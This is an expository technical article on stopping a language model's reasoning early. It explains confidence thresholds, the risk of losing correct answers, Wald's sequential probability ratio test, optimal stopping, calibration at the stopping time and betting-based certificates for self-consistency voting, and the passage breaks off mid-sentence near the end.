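# Stopping AI reasoning early on confidence, and the risk of stopping too soon

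## What it means to stop a model's reasoning early

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In the trace, it sets up equations, tries an approach, checks the result, and sometimes goes back. A special marker separates the trace from the answer. Stopping early means cutting off the trace before the model would have ended it and asking for the answer immediately. This saves time and money, but the model may give a wrong answer where a longer trace would have led to a right one. Statisticians have long studied when to stop gathering evidence, in sequential analysis and optimal stopping, and stopping a model's reasoning early is a new instance of that problem.

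Reasoning can be expensive. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI hides from the customer but bills as output. In an example usage record from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to the Claude models, thinking accounts for 312 of 348 output tokens. When a company runs an open model on its own hardware, reasoning uses processor time, and the user has to wait for it to finish.

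### What the extra tokens buy

Reasoning improves accuracy on average. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to answer without any reasoning, and then let it reason as usual. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 55.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 25.0% to 58.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six recent models with caps of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and accuracy dropped substantially as the cap tightened.

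Accuracy does not rise steadily with more reasoning, though. On the multiple-choice questions of *ReasonLab* (2026), it rose sharply when reasoning was turned on, then nearly levelled off, partly because the models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed at medium effort. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) even found cases where the highest effort setting lowered accuracy, including GPT-5.2 on a coding benchmark.

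Accuracy among unfinished traces can fall at longer budgets even as those that keep running improve, because easier questions finish early and leave the pool. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, studied a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points. Improvement in the traces that kept running added 20.0 points in total, but losing the easier questions took off 24.4.

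On easy questions, much of a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for a marginal gain. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took reasoning traces that had ended in a right answer, cut them after each successive step, and forced an answer each time. Across four models and two sets of mathematics problems, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the earliest cut that gave the right answer. The share was smaller on harder problems. For the smallest model, it fell from 73% on the easiest problems of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, to 46% on the hardest.

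Those figures are probably too high, because the first correct answer can be a lucky guess that the model would have dropped in its next step. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead measured from the point where a model had committed to its final answer, and found that 41–52% of tokens came after that point in five models.

Zhai and colleagues trace models' habit of continuing to check their answers to training. Developers reward a correct final answer regardless of how long the reasoning is, so another round of checking carries no penalty and might catch a mistake. They prove that no finite expected stopping time is optimal under this kind of reward.

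### One trace, seven places to stop

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) includes a trace that shows both the waste of reasoning too long and the danger of stopping too soon. In it, Qwen3-32B works out how old Allen will be in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. One part of the ratio is 162/18 = 9 years, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

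The researchers copied the reasoning trace at chosen checkpoints, ended the copy with the marker that closes the reasoning, and asked for the final answer. The original trace stayed unchanged. An answer obtained this way is called a trial answer.

| Reasoning tokens so far | Share of the trace | Trial answer | A stop here returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 99 | a wrong answer |
| 128 | 12% | 99 | a wrong answer |
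| 256 | 24% | 112 | a wrong answer |
| 384 | 36% | 119 | a wrong answer |
| 512 | 48% | 109 | the right answer |
| 768 | 72% | 109 | the right answer |
| 1,024 | 97% | 109 | the right answer |

Stopping at 256 tokens saves 804 tokens of reasoning but gives the wrong answer, 112 instead of the 109 that the full trace reaches. Stopping at 512 still gives 109 and cuts the total by just over half, from 1,065 tokens to 517, including 5 for the answer in each case.

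All of this is clear only in hindsight, because at 512 tokens nothing in the number 109 marks it as better than the 119 before it. Repetition isn't a safe sign either. The early answer of 99, which is Allen's age today and would be correct without the problem's last clause, came up twice in a row. An agreement rule, which stops when successive trial answers match, would have stopped at 128 tokens with 99 if it required two matching answers, and at 1,024 tokens if it required three. By 1,024 tokens, the interruptions would have used 32 or 33 tokens, leaving a net saving of eight or nine tokens out of 1,065.

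### Three ways to spend less

A static budget sets the same limit on reasoning tokens for every question. The operator cuts off any trace that reaches the limit and takes the trial answer; shorter traces end naturally. Unlike the output caps that vendors offer, a static budget always forces an answer. OpenAI, for example, marks a response as incomplete when it reaches the customer's cap. The response may contain no visible text, but the customer still pays for the reasoning.

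A stopping rule that reads a signal from outside lets the length vary with the question. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, break such rules into a schedule of checkpoints, a score computed from the trace so far, a condition on the score, and the intervention that ends the reasoning. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, write the usual form as

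$$\tau = \min\{t \ge 1 : s_t \ge \lambda\}$$

Reasoning stops at the first step $t$ whose score $s_t$ reaches the threshold $\lambda$. The score may come from trial answers, from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or from a hidden-state classifier. This classifier is a small model trained on the reasoning model's internal activations to predict whether its current answer is right or final. Generating trial answers uses extra tokens. A hidden-state classifier takes little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals and may not transfer to another model or task.

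The alternative is to train the model itself to decide how much to reason. AdaptThink, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, was trained with reinforcement learning to skip the reasoning on easy inputs. Dong and colleagues found that on MATH-500 it used 56.3% fewer tokens than the original model and was slightly more accurate (89.9% against 89.0%). On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, 9.5% of the questions were ones that the original model answered correctly and AdaptThink got wrong. Commercial models now work this way too. Claude, for example, decides for each request whether to think.

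### Confidence, and what it leaves out

A confidence score is a number, read from a model's output or activations, that should track the chance that the model's current answer is right. Dong and colleagues use a common score, the exponential of the average log-probability of the tokens in the trial answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. This measures how strongly the model favours those tokens, but the calculation does not ensure that the score matches how often such answers are right.

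A score is calibrated when answers with a score of $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time, so nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Raw scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Wang and colleagues found that the threshold needed for the same error rate varied substantially between signals, so an operator can infer little about the error rate from a setting of $\lambda = 0.9$ alone.

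A confidence score can be calibrated at every checkpoint and still be miscalibrated at the moment of stopping. Suppose a rule checks the score at two points and stops reasoning when it reaches 0.9. Of 200 questions, 100 score 0.9 at the first check and 90 of their answers are right, while the other 100 score 0.5 and 50 are right. If reasoning continued on all 200, they would all score 0.9 at the second check, where the first group would have 100 right answers and the other group 80. That is 180 of 200, so the score is calibrated at both checks. But the rule stops the first group at the first check, when only 90 of its answers are right. It therefore returns 90 + 80 = 170 right answers, or 85%, even though every answer it returns scored 0.9.

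Confidence in the current answer also doesn't show how further reasoning would change the chance of being right. Zhou and colleagues imagine two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending in a right answer if reasoning continues. Stopping helps if the current answer has a 75% chance of being right, as in the first trace, and hurts if that chance is 25%, as in the second. They also tested how much the current answer's chance of being right can differ from the final answer's. They inserted a false correction at 90 points where a trace held the right answer. A trial answer taken immediately after was right in only 32.2% of cases, but when the model continued reasoning, it ended with the right answer in 93.6%.

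### Counting what a stop loses

For a question $q$, let $F(q) = 1$ if full reasoning gives the right answer and $C(q) = 1$ if the stopping policy does; otherwise each is 0. A premature stop is a stop with $F = 1$ and $C = 0$: the policy answers wrongly, although the full trace would have led the model to the right answer. The lost-correct risk, in the definition of Dong and colleagues, is the share of all questions that suffer one:

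$$R = \Pr(F = 1, C = 0)$$

Every question falls into one of four cells.

| | Policy right | Policy wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning right | nothing lost | premature stop, share $R$ |
| Full reasoning wrong | rescue, share $G$ | wrong either way |

The accuracy of full reasoning is the share in the top left cell plus $R$. The accuracy of the policy is that same share plus $G$. Subtracting one from the other gives

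$$\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{policy}} = R - G \le R$$

A policy with a lost-correct risk of at most 5% therefore lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. But a small drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee a low risk, because rescues can offset losses. On the hardest part of GPQA, a static budget for Qwen3-32B had a risk of 1.0%, yet accuracy rose from 63.0% to 63.7%, so rescues must have been 1.7%. Each test set had 99 questions, so these rates amount to about one question lost and fewer than two rescued. Those numbers are too small to show that stopping helps, but they illustrate why accuracy alone is a poor measure of harm.

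How often stopping early could rescue a right answer depends heavily on how one counts. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line of the trace, and found that 22.1% of Qwen3's traces on GPQA and 33.3% on AIME held a right answer somewhere but ended with a wrong one. The AIME traces averaged about 372 lines, so a right answer had many chances to appear in passing. Zhou and colleagues checked every 512 tokens and put the rate at about 3.4% on MATH-500 and 3.8% on harder olympiad problems. Even a perfect rule with access to the answer key gained only 1.8 and 2.5 points of accuracy on their two main models. Their figures are the better guide to what a working rule could rescue, although the models were small. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), rules that stop on agreement far more often locked in a wrong answer that the trace would have corrected than saved a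 right one.

Early stopping cannot add to $R$ on questions that the model gets wrong either way. These made up 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, depending on the model. A static budget shortens every long trace among them, but a rule that waits for confidence may let the trace run to the end, because the score may never reach the threshold on a problem the model cannot solve. The user still receives a wrong answer on these questions, but lost-correct risk measures only the harm done by stopping, not the reliability of the model itself.

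The 5% limit is also an average over all questions, so a model that answers 59% of them correctly could lose about one in twelve of its right answers. If one question in twenty is of a particular hard type, a policy can lose every right answer on that type and still meet the limit. The operator will not notice from the traffic because, as Dong and colleagues point out, a lost answer looks like any other, and stopping early prevents the model from producing the answer that would expose the loss. Only evidence from outside the confidence score can therefore show when, and for which questions, a model that meets the threshold is right often enough.

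## Wald's sequential test and optimal stopping

The statistical theory of stopping dates from the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered the problem as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, and Abraham Wald solved it. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that weighs the evidence after every observation and stops once it is strong enough, whereas a conventional test fixes the number of observations in advance. Wald's test also provides a way to calculate how strong the evidence must be for a chosen error rate, which a bare confidence threshold does not.

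### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test decides between two hypotheses, $H_0$ and $H_1$, each of which gives every possible observation $x$ a definite probability, $f_0(x)$ or $f_1(x)$. An observation that is twice as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$ doubles the odds on $H_1$. If the observations are independent, these ratios multiply and their logarithms add, so the evidence after $n$ observations is a running total, the log-likelihood ratio:

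$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) keeps sampling while the total $\Lambda_n$ lies between $\log A$ and $\log B$. It accepts $H_1$ when $\Lambda_n$ reaches the upper threshold and $H_0$ when $\Lambda_n$ reaches the lower one.

The thresholds follow from the errors that the operator will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of accepting $H_1$ when $H_0$ is true, and $\beta$ the probability of accepting $H_0$ when $H_1$ is true. Now take all the sequences of observations on which the test ends by accepting $H_1$. Each is at least $B$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$, because the test would not have stopped there otherwise. Their total probability is $1-\beta$ under $H_1$ and $\alpha$ under $H_0$, so $1-\beta \ge B\alpha$. The same argument works at the lower threshold. The lecture notes *The sequential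 probability ratio test* (2003) state the result as two bounds:

$$\alpha \le \frac{1-\beta}{B}, \qquad \beta \le A(1-\alpha)$$

Wald treats both as equalities and solves for the thresholds, which gives $B = (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $A = \beta/(1-\alpha)$. If both error rates are 5%, $B = 19$ and $A = 1/19$. The operator can check the total after every observation without invalidating the bounds, as with later anytime-valid tests.

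Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, both when $H_0$ is true and when $H_1$ is true. The lecture notes call this "unexpectedly strong", since one might have hoped that a test could use fewer observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other. The theorem does not cover cases where neither hypothesis holds, and it does not limit how long a single run can last.

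### A vote with a success rate of 0.6 or 0.4

Suppose an operator collects yes-or-no votes on whether an answer is right. Each vote is a yes with probability 0.6 if the answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. A yes multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a no divides it by 1.5. After $s$ yes votes and $f$ no votes the ratio is $1.5^{\,s-f}$, so the test depends only on $s-f$, the lead of yes votes over no votes. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) studies this case, with a biased coin in place of the votes.

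For 5% errors the ratio must reach 19. Since $\log 19 / \log 1.5 = 7.26$, the operator stops at a lead of 8. The lead moves one vote at a time and therefore lands on the threshold exactly, which turns Wald's bounds into equalities and gives the true error:

$$\frac{1}{1+1.5^8} = 3.8\%$$

A lead of 7 would have given 5.5%, just over the target.

The average number of votes follows from Wald's identity, which is that the average lead at the end equals the average gain per vote times the average number of votes. When the answer is right, the lead ends at +8 in 96.2% of runs and at −8 in the rest, so it averages 7.4. Each vote adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so a run takes an average of 7.4/0.2 = 37 votes. A majority vote with a fixed sample needs about 65 votes for the same 5% error target (65 votes give an error of 5.1% and 67 give 4.8%). It would need about 77 to match the sequential test's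 actual error rate of 3.8%.

Now let the votes arrive in identical pairs, as if a software fault returned every sampled vote twice. The operator still waits for a lead of 8, but that lead contains only four independent votes. The error becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+1.5^4} = 16.5\%$$

which is more than four times what the operator calculated. The test also stops sooner, after about 27 votes instead of 37, so anyone watching only the cost would think it was going well. By the operator's arithmetic each verdict is 96% certain, and in fact 83.5% of them are right.

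### Sampling from several language models

*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies Wald's test to language models that give one of two verdicts, for example on whether a proposed solution is correct. The operator can query several models, each with a price, an average waiting time, and known accuracies for correct and incorrect solutions separately. The operator updates the odds after every reply and stops when either verdict has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This is an SPRT in which the operator also chooses which model to query next.

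That choice depends on how much money and waiting time each model requires per unit of evidence. A model that almost never approves incorrect solutions gives strong evidence when it approves a solution, even if it is slow. Li and colleagues prove that two models are nearly enough when the tolerated error is very small: the most efficient one for confirming correct solutions and the most efficient one for confirming incorrect solutions. The operator queries the model suited to confirming whichever conclusion the evidence currently favors.

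They also compare this with fixing the number of queries in advance. When each reply carries little information and the tolerated error is tiny, the best fixed plan needs four times as many queries as the sequential one. The sequential plan saves less in the vote example because the tolerated error there, 5%, is much larger.

Their experiment used 18 models and a set of 1,084 university-level mathematics questions, each with a candidate solution to judge. Under strict confidence requirements and a penalty that grew linearly with waiting time, the two-model policy came within a few percent of a benchmark that could use all 18. The accuracies, prices and waiting times came from real models, but the replies in each run were simulated by drawing them independently at the measured accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a real model's repeated verdicts on one question are independent.

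Repeated verdicts from the same model could be far from independent. A model with 80% accuracy might judge four questions in five correctly every time and the fifth wrongly every time. If its verdicts were independent, each would multiply the odds by 4, so three matching verdicts would give odds of 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance of being right. The actual chance is still 80%, because the second and third verdicts add no information.

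Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, avoid the independence assumption by guaranteeing only agreement with the full vote of a fixed set of classifiers, such as the decision trees in a random forest. They run the classifiers in random order and stop when the full vote is unlikely to give a different answer. On most of their datasets, this cut the number of classifiers run by a factor of four or more, with a disagreement rate of 0.1%. Any error in the full vote remains, because the guarantee, like lost-correct risk, concerns what stopping adds to the errors of a longer procedure.

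### When each step has a price

Wald's test sets its thresholds from a tolerated error rate, while the theory of optimal stopping starts from the cost of another observation. In the vote example, both lead to a rule that stops at a fixed lead. Pabbaraju and colleagues prove that, whatever a vote costs relative to a mistake, some fixed lead minimises the expected total cost. A lead of 8 is best when a mistake costs as much as roughly 330 to 470 votes. An operator who chooses that lead by asking for 5% errors has in effect assumed that a mistake costs an amount in that range.

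For a reasoning trace, let $a(h)$ be the chance that the model answers correctly if it stops with history $h$, meaning everything seen so far. Let a right answer be worth 1 and each further step cost $c$. The best achievable value $V(h)$ then satisfies a Bellman recursion, an equation that defines the value of a decision through the value of the decisions after it:

$$V(h) = \max\{\,a(h),\; \mathbb{E}[V(h') \mid h] - c\,\}$$

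Here $h'$ is the history after one more step. The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of taking another step and then deciding as well as possible. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) applies this recursion to reasoning traces, with a penalty for each token.

If the number of steps is limited, one can solve the recursion backwards from the last step. Suppose accuracy is 0.6 now, 0.6 after one more step and 0.9 after two, and each step carries a penalty of 0.05.

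| Further steps | Accuracy | Total cost | Accuracy minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

After two steps, the value is 0.9. After one step, it is the larger of 0.6 from stopping and 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from continuing. The value now is the larger of 0.6 from stopping and 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 from continuing, so the model should continue. A rule that looks only one step ahead compares 0.60 for stopping now with 0.55 for stopping after one more step, so it stops and loses 0.20. *Learning When to Think* (2026) proves the general result that the relevant benefit is the best continuation value, which can be large even when the next step alone gains nothing.

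This difficulty arises in practice. In the trace about Allen's age, the first four trial answers were wrong and the fifth was right, so looking one checkpoint ahead from the start would have shown no gain. Voting has the same problem. After one vote, the operator is right 60% of the time. A second vote either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so it never gives a reason to switch and has no immediate value. A one-step rule therefore stops after a single vote, with a 40% chance of error, however little compute each vote takes.

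Computer scientists faced this problem in programs that search for a good move or plan. Rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1991, treats each computation as an action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computations involved. The program should stop and act when no computation has positive value.

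Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, turn this into a formal decision problem. A program decides when to stop computing, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its value is the expected utility of that action minus a fixed amount $c$ for each computation. They show that an optimal program performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by $c$. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, perfect information is worth at most 0.4, so with $c = 0.05$ the average can't exceed eight computations, though a single run can take more.

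They find that the one-step rule "has a tendency to stop too early", because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. But whenever the one-step rule continues, the optimal rule does too. And if the one-step rule would stop in the current state and in every state reachable from it, stopping is optimal. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls a problem monotone when looking one step ahead is enough in this way. The example with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 isn't monotone, because after one step the rule would continue.

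Another step can be worth taking even if it is not expected to raise confidence. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) considers a small model that can hand a question over to a larger one partway through its answer. The probability that the small model's finished answer will be right, given everything seen so far, is a martingale, which means its expected next value equals its present value. Suppose that probability is 0.5 and the next step is equally likely to move it to 0.9 or 0.1, while handing over is worth 0.8 after subtracting a penalty for using the larger model. Handing over now gives 0.8. Waiting gives 0.9 half the time and 0.8 the other half, because the operator hands over only if the probability falls to 0.1. Waiting therefore averages 0.85, so the step is worth taking if the penalty for it is less than 0.05.

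A fixed confidence threshold ignores all of this, and Ehab and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large even if the operator knows $a(h)$ exactly. Their proof uses two kinds of trace with the same current chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 0.1, the two kinds are equally common, and each further step subtracts 0.05 from the value. One kind reaches an answer that is certain to be right after one more step, for a value of 0.95. The other runs for 15 more steps and ends wrong, for a value of −0.75. A threshold must treat both kinds the same way, and it averages 0.1 whether it stops them or continues them. The best rule continues the first kind and stops the second, for an average of 0.525. The ratio of the best rule's average to the threshold's grows without limit as the current chance gets smaller and the bad trace gets longer.

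In practice the gap is much smaller. Ehab and colleagues trained a stopping policy to maximise accuracy minus a penalty per token, and compared it with a classifier that stops at a fixed probability of being correct. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, their policy scored 71.1% with 3,671 tokens, the classifier 70.8% with 4,272, and full reasoning 71.4% with 4,823. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, their policy did slightly worse than FlashThink, which uses a second language model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient. The policy scored 82.7% with 2,189 tokens and FlashThink 82.9% with 2,181. A policy has to learn the continuation value from old traces, and errors in that estimate can erase its theoretical advantage.

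### Calibration at the moment of stopping

Pricing a step requires a trustworthy value for $a(h)$, and so does any threshold on confidence. Let $Y_t = 1$ if the trial answer at step $t$ is right, and let $S_t$ be its confidence score. Suppose the score is calibrated given the whole history, so that $S_t = \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is everything observed up to step $t$. Let $\tau$ be the step at which a stopping rule ends the reasoning. The rule can use only what it has observed, so $h_t$ determines whether $\tau = t$. For any score $p$,

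$$\Pr(Y_\tau = 1, S_\tau = p) = \sum_t \Pr(Y_t = 1, \tau = t, S_t = p) = \sum_t p \Pr(\tau = t, S_t = p) = p \Pr(S_\tau = p)$$

The middle step holds because we assume that, among histories with $\tau = t$ and $S_t = p$, the answer is right a fraction $p$ of the time. Dividing by $\Pr(S_\tau = p)$ shows that answers returned with a score of $p$ are also right a fraction $p$ of the time. A score that meets this assumption therefore stays calibrated under any stopping rule, including one that stops only when the score is high.

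Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, prove the corresponding result for Bayesian odds. If the calculated odds on $H_1$ are 3 to 1 when sampling stops, then $H_1$ is three times as likely as $H_0$ among such cases, whatever the stopping rule. The result depends on the prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data. Hendriksen and colleagues warn that this calibration has limited practical meaning if the prior is a convenient default that nobody fully believes. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that the claim that the stopping rule does not matter holds for purely subjective priors but not for some other kinds.

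Calibration at each fixed step is a weaker property and does not guarantee calibration at the step where reasoning stops, as the earlier example with 200 questions showed. A second example, in which the answers improve between steps, shows where the proof fails. Out of 100 questions, 50 score 0.9 at step one, and a threshold of 0.9 stops them there. If they had continued, they would have scored 0.9 again at step two. Another 20 reach 0.9 only at step two, and the remaining 30 never do.

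| Questions | Right at step one | Right at step two | Right when stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 that score 0.9 at both steps | 45 | 49 | 45 |
| 20 that score 0.9 only at step two | not stopped | 14 | 14 |

At step one, 45 of the 50 answers with a score of 0.9 are right. At step two, 63 of 70 would be right. Both rates are 90%, so the score passes a calibration check at either step. But the policy returns 45 + 14 = 59 right answers out of 70, or 84%.

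The score at step two doesn't account for whether the question had already reached 0.9 at step one. Given that history, the chance of being right is 49/50 = 0.98 for the early group and 14/20 = 0.70 for the late one. A score that used this history would meet the proof's conditions, and the rule would not have stopped the late group at step two. An operator can find the problem by running the whole stopping policy and grading the answers it returns, as methods for certifying a threshold do. Checking each step separately, on traces that all run to the end, won't reveal it.

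### What a guarantee needs

Wald's test assumes known likelihoods, and its thresholds are reliable only if those likelihoods are accurate. If a right answer draws yes votes 55% of the time instead of 60%, stopping at a lead of 8 gives the wrong verdict in 16.7% of cases and takes about 53 votes. At 50%, the test takes 64 votes on average and is wrong half the time. If a question misleads the model, so that a right answer draws yes votes only 45% of the time, the test rejects that answer in 83% of cases. Average accuracy over many questions does not rule out such a question.

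**Independent evidence.** The identical pairs showed how duplication affects separate votes. Trial answers from a single trace are even less independent, because each one builds on all the text before it, so ten matching trial answers don't count as ten independent votes. Shaikh's model also assumes that signals are independent, given whether the final answer is right. Shaikh calls this an idealisation and notes that real token signals are correlated and change in character along the trace.

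The running total in an SPRT measures evidence about one fixed hypothesis. In the Allen trace, the trial answer changed three times, and evidence that 119 is right does not support 109. A rule that adds up confidence in "the current answer" across such changes mixes evidence about different claims. Shaikh's formulation keeps the hypothesis fixed by testing whether the finished answer will be right, but that is a different question from whether to return the current answer.

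The calibration proof doesn't require independent evidence or a fixed hypothesis, because a score that equals the conditional probability already accounts for dependent evidence and a changing hypothesis. This is a demanding requirement, since the score has to reflect the whole history that the stopping rule uses and hold for the questions the system actually receives. Shaikh proves that the excess cost of a stopping policy is bounded by how badly its estimate is calibrated, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. An operator can test a score, or the whole policy, on questions with known answers, but the results apply to future questions only if they resemble the test questions.

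## Sampling many answers until the vote is decided

In self-consistency, the operator sends the model the same question repeatedly, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens that the reasoning traces differ, and takes the most common final answer. Xuezhi Wang and others introduced the method in 2022, and 40 samples per question became a common number. Each sample requires a full trace, so stopping early means generating fewer traces rather than cutting one short.

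Sampling many answers until the vote is decided is the early-stopping method closest to Wald's setting. The question and the model stay the same between draws, and no trace depends on another, so each draw gives answer $a$ with the same probability $\theta_a$, whatever the earlier answers were. Trial answers from a single trace don't have this property.

Sampling until the vote is decided still differs from Wald's test in two ways. First, the operator doesn't know $\theta_a$, or even which answers the model might give. Second, the draws are independent evidence about what the model tends to answer, which may not be the truth. The draws can be independent even if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

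### Stopping when the leader looks secure

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed an early version called Adaptive-Consistency, which checks the vote after every sample. Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. The rule ignores all other answers. It treats the leader's long-run share of the votes between these two as an unknown number $\theta$, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After the votes, $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$, and sampling stops once

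$$\Pr(\theta > \tfrac12 \mid v_1, v_2) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta} > 0.95$$

For four identical answers this gives $1 - (1/2)^5 = 0.969$, so sampling stops. Three identical answers give only 0.938, which is too low. The leader needs six votes if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models of the time. On average, it needed 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it drew 10 samples per question instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%.

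The threshold of 0.95 does not limit the chance of a false leader to 5% on every question, because the calculation treats all values of $\theta$ as equally likely. If the model is evenly split between two answers, the first four samples match 12.5% of the time, and the rule then declares a winner. By the tenth sample, it has declared one 22% of the time.

The problem is more serious when a model gives one particular wrong answer 80% of the time. Its first four samples all give that answer with probability $0.8^4 = 0.41$, and the operator then returns it with a score of 0.969. A vote of 40 samples would almost certainly return the same wrong answer, so the operator has not stopped too soon. The score predicts the result of the vote fairly well, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is right.

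### Building a certificate from bets

More recent methods need no assumption about $\theta$. They use imaginary bets to construct an anytime-valid certificate, whose error bound holds however often the operator checks the vote.

The operator takes the answer of the first sample as the candidate and starts with a wealth of 1. Before each further sample, the operator stakes a fraction $s$ of the current wealth, at even odds, on the next answer matching the candidate. A match multiplies the wealth by $1+s$, and any other answer multiplies it by $1-s$. If the model gives the candidate with probability $\theta$, the average multiplier is

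$$\theta(1+s) + (1-\theta)(1-s) = 1 + s(2\theta - 1)$$

When $\theta$ is at most one half, this is at most 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The stakes may vary between samples, provided the operator sets each stake before seeing the sample. Statisticians call such a process a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value is never more than its present value.

Large wealth is therefore evidence that the candidate has a majority. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, states how strong that evidence is. If $W_n$ is the wealth after $n$ bets and $\theta \le 1/2$, then

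$$\Pr(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose the operator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. The expected wealth is still at most 1. If the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability $P$, those cases contribute at least $P/\alpha$ to the expectation, so $P$ can't exceed $\alpha$. So the rule is to stop sampling and certify the candidate when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

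With $\alpha = 0.05$, the wealth has to reach 20. The table shows how it grows with a constant stake of one half.

| Later samples that match | Later samples that differ | Wealth | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1 | continue |
| 7 | 0 | 17.1 | continue |
| 8 | 0 | 25.6 | certify |
| 9 | 1 | 19.2 | continue |
| 10 | 1 | 28.8 | certify |

The certificate requires nine identical answers, counting the first sample, compared with four for the Beta rule. In return, when the model is evenly split between two answers, the chance of ever certifying one is at most 5%, compared with 22% by the tenth sample under the Beta rule.

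The stake affects only the speed. Wealth grows fastest with a stake of $2\theta - 1$, known as the Kelly bet, which the operator can estimate from earlier samples. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, show that with such estimates, when $\alpha$ is small, the number of samples is roughly

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\theta \log 2\theta + (1-\theta)\log 2(1-\theta)}$$

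For $\alpha = 0.05$ this comes to about 6 samples if the model gives the candidate 95% of the time, 16 at 80% and 150 at 60%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the candidate is right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time would also get a certificate for it after about 16 samples.

### What three certificates cover

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) introduced the Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC). It averages the evidence over many possible values of the leader's share, so the operator doesn't have to choose one stake and the guarantee still holds. The paper describes the MMC as certifying that the vote has found the model's most frequent answer. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as certifying an absolute majority, which is a stronger claim. A betting test can support either claim, depending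 on whether the operator bets on the leader against the runner-up or against all other answers combined.

The difference matters when answers are scattered. If a model gives one answer 40% of the time and no other answer more than 10%, the vote has a clear winner that no majority test should certify. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, handle this case by testing whether an answer chosen in advance is the single most frequent one. They bet on the target against the runner-up and ignore votes for anything else, so with a stake of $\lambda$ the wealth is

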